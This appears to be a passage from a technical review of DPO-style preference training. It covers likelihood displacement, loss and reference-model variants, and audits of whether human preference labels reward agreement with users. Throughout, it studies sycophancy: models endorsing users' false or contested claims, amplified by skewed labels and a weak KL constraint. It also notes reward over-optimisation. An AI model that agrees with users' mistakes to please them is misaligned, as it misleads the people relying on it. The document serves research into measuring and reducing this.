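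In their DPO runs, every type of answer they tracked became less likely, including paraphrases and unrelated sentences. To find where the probability went, they recorded the log-probability of the model's top-ranked token at each position in the chosen answer. The sum of these values rose from −113 to −63 in eight epochs, which shows that the model's predictions became much more concentrated. The top-ranked tokens can't be read as an answer the model would give, because the model predicted each one from the preceding text of the chosen answer rather than from its own previous tokens.

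Razin and colleagues dispute that squeezing causes displacement. Ren and Sutherland derived squeezing from only the downward push on the rejected token, with the hidden embedding held fixed. Under that assumption, a full DPO step on single tokens is the free-logit case, in which the chosen token's probability never falls. Ren and Sutherland accept that the upward push on the chosen token cancels squeezing when both tokens follow the same text, but argue that squeezing still dominates when the contexts differ.

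In long answers, the contexts usually differ because, once the two answers diverge, the rejected answer's later tokens follow text that the chosen answer doesn't contain. No direct push on a chosen token then cancels their effect. So although the proof by Razin and colleagues shows that squeezing can't explain the single-token results, it leaves open how much squeezing contributes in ordinary training. Both mechanisms could operate in the same run.

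Later studies mostly refine the squeezing explanation. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) traces the problem to "easy negatives", rejected answers that the model already finds very unlikely. The loss on such a pair is small, but the gradient that lowers the rejected answer's probability can remain disproportionately large. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* attributes squeezing to errors that grow rapidly in directions where the loss curves sharply. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, extends the analysis to GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that also lowers the probability of bad answers, so the problem is not limited to DPO.

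Jian and colleagues state that when the chosen answer becomes less likely, the lost probability goes mainly to the most likely answer. This seems too general. In the single-token analysis by Razin and colleagues, the largest proportional gains go to tokens whose vectors align with the chosen-minus-rejected direction, whatever their starting probability. The 11 × 12 experiment described earlier doesn't test this claim, because its chosen answers became more likely.

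### Holding up the chosen answer

The most direct remedy adds a term to the loss that rewards a high probability for the chosen answer. Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, use

DPO loss − α × log π(chosen) / length of the chosen answer.

The method is called Iterative RPO because it is repeated in rounds. In each round, the current model generates new answers and is trained on pairs built from them, with a copy from the start of the round as the reference model. PlurPO, a method for reducing sycophancy, uses the same loss as Iterative RPO.

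With α = 1, beta = 0.1 and an answer of 200 tokens, the extra term is weak at first. It gives the chosen answer's log-probability a weight of 1/200, or 0.005, while DPO gives it 0.05. DPO's weight shrinks as the margin grows, but the extra term's weight stays at 0.005. At a margin of 4.6, DPO's weight is 0.001, so the extra term accounts for most of the upward push on the chosen answer's log-probability.

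Pang and colleagues tested this on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, with a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. They sampled 30 solutions per problem and paired correct solutions with incorrect ones. One round of plain DPO raised accuracy from 55.6% to 61.8%, while one round with the extra term raised it to 73.1%. The chosen solutions became less likely under plain DPO and more likely with the term. Supervised fine-tuning on the correct solutions alone reached 65.2% and made the incorrect solutions more likely too, so training against the rejected solutions also helped. Maths is a favourable case for this remedy because few answers are correct, so almost any probability that leaves the chosen solutions goes to wrong ones.

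DPO-Positive, which Pal and colleagues proposed in 2024, changes the loss only when the chosen answer has fallen below its starting probability. As Razin and colleagues describe it, the loss then gives extra weight to the chosen answer's log-probability. For the earlier policy, with log-ratios of −5 (chosen) and −12 (rejected), doubling the weight on the chosen answer reduces the difference from 7 to 2 and raises the loss at beta = 0.1 from 0.40 to 0.60. That is still below the starting loss of 0.69, so the extra weight would have to be larger for such a fall to increase the loss overall.

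*The Alignment Tax Is Graded* found that adding an SFT term largely kept the chosen answers from becoming less likely, apart from a brief dip. However, such a term directly constrains only the chosen answers. In the refusal experiment, Razin and colleagues found that adding an SFT term stopped the refusal rate from dropping but raised it less than filtering the data did.

### Pushing less on the rejected answer

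Mouiche and Bahi limit the downward push instead. Their method, Gate-DPO, multiplies the rejected answer's log-ratio in the loss by a gate between 0 and 1:

gate = σ(50 × (s − 0.10)),

where s is the geometric mean of the probabilities the policy gives to the rejected answer's tokens. At s = 0.3 the gate is almost exactly 1 and training proceeds as in DPO. At s = 0.10 it is 0.5, and at s = 0.05 it is 0.08. A policy can then gain little by suppressing an answer it already finds very unlikely. The gate also keeps the margin from growing through suppression alone, so the upward push on the chosen answer lasts longer.

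They compared several methods on the Anthropic pairs with the smallest Pythia model. The table shows average changes in log-probability from the SFT model.

| Method | Gap between chosen and rejected | Chosen answers | Unrelated answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +14.45 | −11.90 | −27.55 |
| SFT on both answers, then DPO | +8.86 | −12.20 | −20.27 |
| DPO-Shift | +14.81 | −10.60 | −25.07 |
| IPO | +8.48 | −0.95 | −7.82 |
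| Cal-DPO | +7.77 | +1.03 | −3.02 |
| Gate-DPO | +8.48 | +1.17 | −1.42 |

Gating stopped the fall but also made the gap smaller. Cal-DPO, which trains the implicit rewards towards fixed targets, did nearly as well on the chosen answers without a gate. Mouiche and Bahi report similar benefits in models of up to 7 billion parameters, and the gated versions generally did better in pairwise comparisons of the models' answers.

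The second row tests a remedy by Ren and Sutherland, who fine-tune the model on both the chosen and the rejected answers before DPO, so that the rejected ones are no longer unlikely. In their own test, after four epochs of DPO, ChatGPT picked the resulting model's answers 69% of the time and Claude picked them 60% of the time. In the Pythia comparison, the remedy somewhat reduced the drop in probability for unrelated answers, but not for the chosen ones. It would also be an awkward remedy for sycophancy, since the model would first learn to imitate the sycophantic answers.

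*DPO-Shift* (2025) reduces the weight of every rejected answer by the same factor. It proves that this raises the chosen answer's probability but reduces the margin, and reports that the method largely eliminated displacement in Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2 7B. Mouiche and Bahi saw little benefit in their much smaller model, so the result may depend on the model or on the choice of factor. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) replaces the KL divergence in the derivation with other measures of distance and identifies a condition they must meet to resist displacement. Its theory covers the best policy for a given loss but doesn't describe how the policy changes during training.

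Keeping the chosen answer from becoming less likely does not necessarily improve the model's answers. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* cites a 2026 study by Li in which none of 20 DPO variants beat plain DPO after correction for multiple comparisons. In September 2026, *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* still listed displacement as a critical problem for DPO and related methods.

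### Removing the pairs that cause it

Filtering changes the training data instead of the loss. Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of refusal pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores. DPO on this subset raised refusal rates more than adding an SFT term did on the full set. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well, but keeping more lowered refusal rates. Pairs with one refusal and one non-refusal tended to have low scores, so the filter mostly removed pairs in which both answers refused or neither did.

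Discarding at least 85% of the data is acceptable when training for a single behaviour. For a general assistant, it could remove many of the comparisons that teach accuracy or style, and Razin and colleagues leave open whether the score is useful for general instruction following. The score also depends on the model, so a developer has to recompute it for each new starting checkpoint.

### Which answer gains when a sycophantic one loses?

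Suppose a user insists that 18 − 12 is 5, and a preference pair ranks "No, it is 6" above "Yes, well done!" DPO will lower the probability of the second answer relative to the first. The lost probability may go to the correction or to a vague reply that avoids the question. It may also go to another agreeing reply, such as "Yes, that's right", as the free-logit example with a rare chosen answer showed. Squeezing would favour that reply if it is already the most likely one. The logged loss or margin would look the same in all these cases.

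The refusal experiment suggests that pairs are riskier when both answers take the same stance. A pair that prefers a gentle correction to a harsh one resembles a pair of two refusals, and training on it could move probability from correcting the user to agreeing. Pairs that prefer a correction to an agreement should be safer, because the two answers differ in whether they agree with the user. This is an inference from refusals, and sycophantic answers may behave differently. There are also many acceptable ways to correct a false claim, so a fall in the probability of the chosen correction can be harmless if other corrections become more likely.

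Razin and colleagues, Ren and Sutherland, and Mouiche and Bahi do not report separate measurements for pairs in which one answer endorses a user's mistake and the other corrects it. The closest evidence is the single-token experiment, in which training models to prefer "No" over "Never" made some of them more likely to agree with a statement, but no user in those prompts was pressing a false claim. To measure displacement for sycophancy, researchers would need to track the probabilities of several corrections and several agreements for each prompt, including some absent from the training pairs, and then sample replies to see how often the model agrees.

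## Experiments that change the reference model or the strength of its hold

In theory, beta and the reference model together determine where a DPO-trained policy ends up. Several groups have tested this by changing beta, replacing the reference model, removing it or updating it during training. Almost all of them scored the general quality of the answers, so their results are better evidence about drift than about agreement with users.

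### Varying beta

In *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024) varied beta for two 7-billion-parameter SFT models. One was based on Mistral-7B, and the other was Tülu-2-7B, a fine-tuned Llama 2. They trained both on 64,000 UltraFeedback pairs, with each SFT model as its own reference. The scores below are win percentages, corrected for answer length, from AlpacaEval 2, in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers to about 800 instructions with GPT-4's own. The last two columns show the share of held-out pairs in which the policy gave the chosen answer a higher probability than the rejected one.

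| Beta | Mistral score | Tülu score | Mistral pairs ranked correctly | Tülu pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model, no DPO | 7.57 | 8.50 | 43.5% | 43.9% |
| 0.1 | 14.03 | 9.38 | 49.5% | 46.2% |
| 0.05 | 13.29 | 9.96 | 51.3% | 48.3% |
| 0.02 | 16.06 | 10.46 | 54.4% | 53.6% |
| 0.01 | 16.25 | 7.86 | 60.5% | 60.5% |
| 0.005 | 12.36 | degenerate text | 70.4% | 68.0% |

Two well-known earlier projects had set beta to 0.1 for these models, and a weaker constraint did better. But the best setting was close to the point of failure. Halving beta from 0.01 lowered the Mistral model's score by almost four points, and at 0.005 the Tülu model no longer wrote usable text. Ranking accuracy kept rising as beta fell, so a policy can reverse more of its reference model's rankings while its answers get worse.

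Liu and colleagues also compared token probabilities before and after training. At smaller values of beta, the probabilities of a small group of tokens changed far more than the rest. The probability of the token that ends an answer fell most, and the models wrote longer answers. Beta applies to whole answers, so it doesn't prevent extreme changes to single tokens.

### Borrowing a stronger reference model

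Liu and colleagues then kept the same two policies but replaced the reference model with a more capable one. They tried Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, which scores 20.55 on AlpacaEval 2, and Llama 3 70B Instruct, which scores 34.40. The table gives the best score across the beta values tested.

| Policy | Own SFT model as reference | Mistral-Instruct as reference | Llama 3 70B as reference |
|---|---|---|---|
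| Mistral | 16.25 | 20.25 | 15.37 |
| Tülu 2 | 10.46 | 7.85 | 11.17 |

Each policy did best with a reference model from its own family. With Mistral-Instruct as its reference, Tülu scored below its starting score of 8.50, and its text degenerated at every beta of 0.1 or less. Liu and colleagues suggest that the reference model has to resemble the policy. This is plausible, but the evidence is thin because they tested only two policies and two borrowed reference models. The best beta was 1 with a suitable borrowed model, compared with 0.01 or 0.02 with the policy's own SFT model. Beta is therefore a poor measure of the constraint's strength unless we know which reference model was used.

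The choice of reference model matters partly because a borrowed one changes the gradient, since margins no longer start at zero. Suppose the policy is equally likely to agree with a mistaken user or correct them, and the borrowed model favours agreement 20 to 1. At beta = 1, a pair whose label favours the correction starts with a margin of +3.0 and a σ term of 0.05. If the label favours agreement, the margin is −3.0 and the σ term is 0.95. DPO would at first give about 20 times as much weight to pairs whose labels favour agreement. A more capable reference model could therefore make a policy more sycophantic, but Liu and colleagues did not measure this.

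### Training without a reference model

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, remove the reference model and use the loss

−log σ(β × average log π(chosen) − β × average log π(rejected) − γ),

where each average is over the answer's tokens and γ is a target margin. They recommend a beta of 2 to 2.5 and a γ of 0.5 to 1.5. Because of the averaging, a beta of 2 on a 200-token answer corresponds to a DPO beta of 0.01, the value in Liu and colleagues' best run with Mistral.

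ORPO, from Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, combines SFT and preference training in one stage. Its loss is

SFT loss on the chosen answer − λ log σ(log odds(chosen) − log odds(rejected)).

The odds of an answer are p/(1 − p), where p is the geometric mean of its token probabilities. If p is 0.5 for the chosen answer and 0.4 for the rejected one, the odds are 1 and 0.67, and the preference term is 0.51. Weighted by a λ of 0.1, it adds only 0.05 to an SFT loss of 0.69. ORPO thus mostly trains the model to imitate the chosen answer, with a mild penalty on the rejected one. Hong and colleagues added the penalty because SFT on chosen answers alone had also made the rejected answers more likely.

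Meng and colleagues compared these methods in four settings. The table shows length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 scores.

| Starting model | SFT | DPO | ORPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, SFT on public data | 8.4 | 15.1 | 14.7 | 21.5 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 17.1 | 26.8 | 24.5 | 32.1 |
| Llama 3 8B, SFT on public data | 6.2 | 18.2 | 12.2 | 22.0 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 26.0 | 40.3 | 28.5 | 44.7 |

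SimPO did best in every comparison. Hong and colleagues had reported that ORPO beat Zephyr, a Mistral model trained using DPO with a beta of 0.1, but Liu and colleagues found that DPO with a beta of 0.01 scored 16.25, ahead of ORPO's 14.7.

SimPO changes several things at once, so its success doesn't show that the reference model was limiting DPO's performance. When Liu and colleagues deleted the reference model from the DPO loss, the best score fell from 16.25 to 12.84 and the answers became about twice as long. Similarly, when Meng and colleagues removed the averaging from SimPO, the first Mistral model's score fell from 21.5 to 11.9, below DPO's, and its answers became long and repetitive. In DPO, dividing by the reference model's probability partly offsets the effect of length, so a method without a reference model needs another way to correct for length.

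Meng and colleagues also measured how far the policies had moved, and found that the KL divergence stayed fairly small under SimPO although nothing in the loss limits it. They attribute this to a low learning rate, varied training data and the robustness of language models. However, they measured it on held-out chosen answers, so it could miss drift in the answers the policy itself generates. They also warn that, without explicit regularisation, a model trained with SimPO could in principle reach a low loss while its text degenerates.

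Removing the reference model also changes the optimal policy. Liu and colleagues proved that the DPO loss without a reference model corresponds to maximising reward plus beta times entropy, a measure of how spread out the policy's answers are. The optimal policy is then proportional to exp(reward/beta), as if the reference model gave every answer the same probability. In the earlier example with rewards of 0, 1 and 2, the probabilities at beta = 1 become 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67, instead of 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34. An existing habit of correcting users would not affect this optimal policy, but some of the habit could survive in practice because training still starts from the SFT model.

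In *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, Çağatan and Akgün (2025) extended this result to SimPO and tested the entropy objective in reinforcement learning, where the policy keeps generating new answers. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. At a learning rate that worked well with a KL penalty, all three models over-optimised the reward without one. The 2.8-billion-parameter model failed to beat its SFT model even at learning rates 10 and 20 times lower. Where training stayed stable, the smallest model did about as well without the entropy term as with it. Each result comes from a single run, but together they suggest that some of SimPO's stability comes from its fixed dataset.

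Longer training can also make a model's outputs degenerate. *ECHO* (2026) reports that 0.7% of a SimPO model's outputs were degenerate after a standard amount of training and 28% after three times as much. When training updated all the model's parameters, the share rose from 0.7% to 80%. SimPO remained stable when training used SimPO's own Llama 3 checkpoint and settings. A reference model doesn't guarantee stability. With another loss, which ranks answers by their per-token scores, 99% of outputs were degenerate whether or not training used a reference model.

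*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) argues that SimPO's target margin keeps pushing the policy after the chosen answer is ahead, until the gap in average log-probability reaches γ/β. The push actually continues past that point, because the σ term is still 0.5 there. The paper concludes that the push drives the model towards overconfidence whether or not its answers are true. But the derivation doesn't measure truth, and the direction of the push depends on which answers the labels favour.

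### Several reference models

Le, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Reference Preference Optimization for Large Language Models*, replace the single reference probability in the DPO loss with a weighted harmonic mean:

π_ref(y) = 1 / (α₁/π₁(y) + α₂/π₂(y) + …),

where the weights α add up to one. A harmonic mean stays close to its smallest value, so one doubtful reference model can hold an answer down. Suppose two equally weighted models agree with a false claim 30% and 1% of the time. If we treat agreement and correction as single answers, the combined reference agrees about 2.3% of the time after rescaling, whereas a simple average would give 15.5%.

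The added models may assign very different probabilities from the model the policy started from, which can make training unstable. Le and colleagues therefore limit how far the added models' log-probabilities can differ from the starting model's. They also give more weight to whichever model separates the two answers more sharply, even if it ranks the wrong answer higher. On three small datasets, their method's accuracy at ranking test pairs was 0.3 to 6.5 percentage points higher than DPO's.

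*Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs* (Wu and Echarghaoui, 2025) casts doubt on this advantage. Wu and Echarghaoui trained a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, using seven reference models with up to 14 billion. On a safety dataset, DPO with a single reference model beat every multi-reference method for six of the seven models. On UltraFeedback, only one multi-reference method did better than DPO, by a margin within the noise, and Le and colleagues' original method broke down numerically within five batches.

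Wu and Echarghaoui conclude that the choice of reference model matters little and that the reference model serves mainly as a check on grammatical coherence. Their data can't establish the second point, because they measured how the policy ranked existing answers, not what it wrote. Each run also used only 5,000 pairs, which left the policy little time to drift from the reference model. Liu and colleagues, who trained for longer and scored answers the policy wrote, found that an unsuitable reference model could ruin the policy.

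### Updating the reference model during training

*Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2024) keeps the DPO loss but updates the reference model during training, using the policy's parameters. A hard update replaces the reference model with a copy of the policy after a fixed number of steps. A soft update, made at every step, sets the reference model's parameters to a weighted average of their current values and the policy's.

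Hard updates loosen the constraint in a way we can calculate. If each round reached the best policy for its reference model, then after k rounds the policy would be proportional to

π_ref(y) exp(k × r(y)/β),

which is the optimum for a single round at beta/k. Suppose judges prefer agreement 60–40 and the original model agrees 30% of the time. At beta = 1, one round would raise agreement to 39%, three rounds to 59% and ten to 96%.

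Soft updates go further. In the main Pythia experiments, each step set the reference model's parameters to a weighted average of 60% policy and 40% old reference model, so after five steps only 1% of the original reference model remained. The reference model then stays just behind the policy, margins stay close to zero and the σ term stays near 0.5, which is nearly the same as training without the fading weight. The models still wrote good answers, so a constant weight cannot be the only cause of the collapse that Rafailov and colleagues saw in unlikelihood training.

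On Llama 3 8B after SFT on public data, the AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 18.2 with DPO to 27.3 with soft updates and 27.7 with hard ones. When training started from the Instruct model, the score rose from 40.3 with DPO to 43.5 with soft updates and 42.8 with hard ones. Gorbatovski and colleagues took the DPO scores from Meng and colleagues instead of rerunning DPO, so small differences in set-up may account for some of the gain. In direct comparisons on Pythia models, the gains were smaller and less consistent.

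They also plotted answer quality against KL divergence from the original SFT model. Quality under ordinary DPO began to fall as the divergence grew, while the updated versions reached a higher peak at a greater divergence. At the same divergence, the updated versions usually wrote better answers. Distance from the reference model therefore doesn't determine quality, and there is no reason to expect it to determine agreement either.

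Repeatedly updating the reference model can also compound errors in the labels. In *TPMM-DPO*, Fu and Xue (2026) ran three rounds of DPO on a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model, using each round's policy as the next reference model. They flipped some of the labels at random. The table shows how often a GPT-4.1-nano judge preferred the trained model's answers to the SFT model's. In the last column, the reference model is instead a learned average of the policies from earlier rounds.

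| Labels flipped | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 3, averaged reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 58.2% | 62.0% | 63.9% | 70.8% |
| 10% | 56.8% | 61.5% | 59.7% | 68.4% |
| 30% | 53.0% | 55.4% | 53.2% | 58.9% |
| 70% | 49.2% | 46.7% | 42.8% | 46.4% |

Averaging helped when most labels were right, but training still failed when most were wrong. A dataset whose labels usually favour agreement with mistaken users would resemble the bottom row on those prompts. Fu and Xue say that a large beta can let the policy drift too far, but beta has the opposite effect in the loss they use. Their experiments don't test the claim because they kept beta at 0.1 throughout.

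Two other designs change the reference model for different reasons. *Dual-Difficulty Curriculum Learning for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) updates it only when the estimated KL divergence passes a threshold. This limits drift between updates but not total drift. *Pre-DPO* (2025) runs DPO once, then starts again from the SFT model with the trained policy as the reference. Pairs that the first run learned well then start with negative margins, so they get more weight. At beta = 0.1, a pair whose log-ratio gap had grown by 22 would start with a σ term of 0.90, and one whose gap had shrunk by 22 would start at 0.10. If the model learned to agree with users in the first run, the second run would give more weight to the pairs it learned this from.

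### Penalising the reference model's most likely answer

All the methods so far train only on answers in the preference pairs. Sun (2026), in *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization*, adds the answer that the reference model produces when it picks its most likely token at every step. The loss becomes

DPO loss + λ × w × penalty,

where the penalty rises with the average log-probability the policy gives to this answer. The weight w is zero if the policy already gives the chosen answer a higher probability than the rejected one. Otherwise, in the best version, it equals the gap between their log-probabilities.

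In Sun's experiments, pushing the policy away from its reference model's default answer improved general quality. Training Llama 3 8B Instruct this way gave a length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 score of 46.35, compared with 41.84 for DPO and 44.01 for SimPO. For Gemma 2 9B, the corresponding scores were 78.22, 66.90 and 73.08.

This could help with the problem at the end of the previous section, where probability taken from one agreeing reply moves to another that the model already favours. The penalty directly lowers the probability of the reference model's default reply, which helps if that reply endorses the user's mistake but does harm if it is a good correction. Sun acknowledges that researchers still need to work out when default replies should be penalised. The weight also depends on total log-probabilities, so it will often be positive just because the chosen answer is longer.

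### The missing test of sycophancy

No published study appears to vary beta or the reference model and measure sycophancy. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) measures it after DPO, but with beta fixed at 0.1, the default in a common training library. Blank and colleagues varied the number of preference pairs instead. Sycophancy rose with the amount of data, roughly in step with how well the model learned the DPO objective, and took at least 75,000 pairs to reach the level of the released DPO checkpoint. They conclude that sycophancy is a feature of preference learning itself. But more data also means more training steps and usually more drift, so we can't tell from this result whether a tighter constraint would have prevented the increase.

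A direct test would start from one SFT checkpoint with public data, such as Olmo 3's, and train it on the same pairs at several values of beta. It would need two versions of the dataset, one with labels that slightly favour agreeing with mistaken users and one with labels that slightly favour correcting them. The table shows the agreement rates that the formula in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* predicts for an ideal policy that starts at 30% agreement, with beta defined as in DPO.

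| Labels favouring agreement | beta = 0.1 | beta = 0.05 | beta = 0.02 | beta = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 39% | 49% | 76% | 96% |
| 49% | 22% | 16% | 5% | 0.8% |

Real models would not match these figures exactly, but the two rows should move apart as beta falls. If agreement rose in both, the cause would have to be something other than the labels' preference between agreement and correction. If agreement barely changed in either, beta would matter less in practice than in theory. Beta also affects how fast the model learns, so the experimenters would need to compare runs at equal KL divergence, measured on answers the policies generate, as well as after equal numbers of steps.

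Another set of runs would keep the starting policy and the data fixed and change only the reference model, using one copy trained to correct users and another trained to agree with them. SimPO, which has no reference model, could serve as a comparison. Every experiment should use several random seeds. It should also include both users who are right and users who are wrong, because a policy that disagrees with users whether or not they are right, or that has become incoherent, would also agree less often.

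## Audits of preference data: do the labels reward agreement?

A low beta can amplify a preference for agreement only if the labels contain one. Researchers can check for this preference by comparing the chosen and rejected answers in existing datasets, without training a model. The three main audits all include HH-RLHF, the Anthropic dialogue data used in several of the experiments above.

### The regression behind the common explanation

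The belief that human labels favour agreement comes largely from Sharma and colleagues. They took 15,000 random pairs from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF and had GPT-4 compare the two answers in each pair on 23 features, including how truthful, empathetic and authoritative they were and how closely they matched the user's stated or implied beliefs. Each comparison scored +1, −1 or 0 for a tie. They then used logistic regression to predict the crowdworker's choice from the scores, which amounts to a Bradley–Terry model whose reward gap is a weighted sum of features.

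The regression predicted 71.3% of held-out choices correctly, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. No single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points, so an answer with the strongest feature would win about 56% of comparisons with otherwise equal answers. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though authoritativeness ranked higher in some reruns that left out part of the data or one of the features. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to win.

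This is weaker evidence about sycophancy than people often assume. The 56% ceiling applies when the two answers are equally truthful, but an answer that endorses a user's mistake is usually less truthful than one that corrects it. If truthfulness and belief-matching had equal weights, they would cancel and the judges would split evenly. The regression also gives belief-matching the same weight whether the user is right or wrong, so it can't detect whether the judges' preference for agreement differs between the two cases.

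Sharma and colleagues therefore tested replies to mistaken users directly, using 266 common misconceptions. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored a persuasive endorsement of the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction that explained the error above the endorsement, but for the hardest misconceptions it still scored the endorsement higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers also tended to prefer the explained corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The conditions were demanding, because each endorsement was the highest-scoring of 4,096 samples and the crowdworkers could not look anything up. But the crowdworkers did not necessarily hold the misconception, and people judging replies to their own mistakes might be more lenient towards endorsements.

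### A grader that checks whether the user is right

Bhattacharjee and colleagues built an automated grader to make the distinction that the regression does not. A language model first labels each claim the user makes as valid, partially valid, invalid, unsupported, contested, value-based or unverifiable. It then rates the answer's agreeableness on a seven-point scale from 0 (strong challenge) to 6 (explicit validation). Together, the two labels identify inappropriate agreement and its opposite, a challenge to a valid claim.

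The grader can also detect implicit agreement. In one example, a tenant whose daughter fell ill from mould wants to use several accounts to ruin the landlord's ratings. Sympathy for the daughter is appropriate, but a reply that treats the fake reviews as honest feedback is sycophantic.

On 299 test answers, the grader matched the majority verdict of three of the paper's authors 92% of the time. In all 24 disagreements, the grader labelled the answer as inappropriate agreement and the human majority did not. Its absolute rates of inappropriate agreement are therefore probably too high, but comparisons between chosen and rejected answers should be less affected, because the same grader scores both.

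Bhattacharjee and colleagues applied it to three datasets of human choices. In HH-RLHF, crowdworkers picked the more helpful answer as if they had written the request. Chatbot Arena is a public site where users vote between answers, usually from two different models. Community Alignment asked annotators in five countries to choose among four answers, and the audit compares each choice with the three alternatives. The audit took up to 50,000 examples from each dataset, of which 41,783 in total contained a claim and could be graded.

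| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs compared | 18,060 | 12,759 | 32,891 |
| Chosen answer more agreeable | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Both equally agreeable | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Chosen answer less agreeable | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Gap, more minus less (points) | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |

The gaps look small partly because so many pairs are ties. When the two answers differed, judges chose the more agreeable one 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% of the time in Community Alignment.

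Two other language models regraded many of the pairs, and their grades also showed a positive gap in all three datasets. But any two graders chose the same answer as more agreeable, or both called a tie, only 54% to 61% of the time. The averages are therefore much more reliable than the grade for any one pair, and a developer who used such a grader to filter individual pairs would make many mistakes.

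### When the user is wrong

All these figures mix users who were right with users who were wrong. The next table gives the gap for some kinds of claim.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
| Contested, factual | +9.8 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
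| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement is often largest where agreement is appropriate. This fits the results for HH-RLHF, where the gap for invalid moral claims is less than a quarter of the gap for valid factual ones, but not the results for Chatbot Arena, where the largest gap in the table is for invalid moral claims.

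Some of these estimates may be imprecise, because the paper reports any category with more than 100 pairs. If a category had 100 pairs and half were ties, the margin of error would be about 13 points either way. A measured gap of +23.4 would still be clearly above zero, but with a measured gap of −2.3, the true gap could easily be zero.

Judges also favoured agreeable answers more strongly when the user seemed defensive or wanted validation. For valid claims in Chatbot Arena, the gap was +21.8 points with such users and +13.4 with users who invited criticism. When users who invited criticism were wrong, Chatbot Arena voters slightly preferred the less agreeable answer (−3.5), while the gap in HH-RLHF was still +6.7. Higher stakes had no consistent effect. The gap rose from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Chatbot Arena but fell from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF.

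The most useful comparison for DPO uses pairs in which exactly one answer agrees inappropriately. These resemble the mixed pairs in the theory of how preference training amplifies agreement. The last two columns below show the results of applying that theory's formula to the judges' preferences, for an ideal policy that initially agrees with false claims 30% of the time.

| Dataset | Only the chosen answer wrongly agrees | Only the rejected answer wrongly agrees | Wins for the wrongly agreeing answer | Ideal policy, beta = 1 | Ideal policy, beta = 0.1 |
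|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 8.8% | 6.4% | 58% | 37% | 91% |
| Chatbot Arena | 10.9% | 8.8% | 55% | 35% | 78% |
| Community Alignment | 6.6% | 6.5% | 50% | 30% | 33% |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe chosen answers in the first two datasets as only slightly more likely than rejected ones to agree inappropriately. That is accurate as a share of all pairs, where the excess is about two percentage points. In theory, however, a slight preference is enough to raise agreement a great deal at a beta of 0.1. The earlier caveats about this formula apply, so its results are not predictions for real training runs. Random grading errors would also pull the win rates towards 50% and hide part of any real preference.

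Judges also penalised answers that wrongly challenged a valid claim. When only one of the two answers did this, they preferred the other 74% of the time in Chatbot Arena, 59% in HH-RLHF and 61% in Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena voters rejected wrongful corrections much more consistently than they favoured answers that wrongly agreed with them.

### Warm answers and unchallenged assumptions

*ELEPHANT* compares chosen and rejected answers on three kinds of social sycophancy. Validation means affirming the user's feelings or perspective, indirectness means hedging instead of giving clear guidance, and framing means accepting the assumptions in the user's question. The comparison covers 1,445 requests for advice from the LMSys, UltraFeedback and PRISM datasets, plus 10,000 random pairs from HH-RLHF.

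| | Advice, chosen | Advice, rejected | HH-RLHF, chosen | HH-RLHF, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation | 38% | 33% | 5% | 4% |
| Indirectness | 58% | 54% | 47% | 41% |
| Framing | 18% | 19% | 55% | 55% |

The differences in validation and indirectness are statistically significant, but those in framing are not. Judges favoured a warmer, more tentative style, which can accompany either a correction or an endorsement. They did not significantly favour accepting a flawed assumption (framing), which is the closest of the three to leaving a mistake uncorrected. The results therefore support a narrower claim than the paper's conclusion that preference optimisation rewards social sycophancy.

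The audit also doesn't check whether the validation was deserved. Someone describing a bereavement should get a sympathetic answer, and a preference for that answer isn't evidence of how judges treat false claims. The advice figures are weak evidence about UltraFeedback, the dataset used in many of the DPO experiments above. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the work, found a similar pattern in 1,404 advice requests, but only 99 of them came from UltraFeedback.

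### Who labels, and under what instructions

The contrast between Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment suggests that the same person might label differently under different instructions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues propose that Chatbot Arena voters pick the answer they personally like, while Community Alignment annotators think more about values. Asking annotators to choose the answer they would want as the user leaves more room for flattery than asking which answer is accurate or which would serve the user best.

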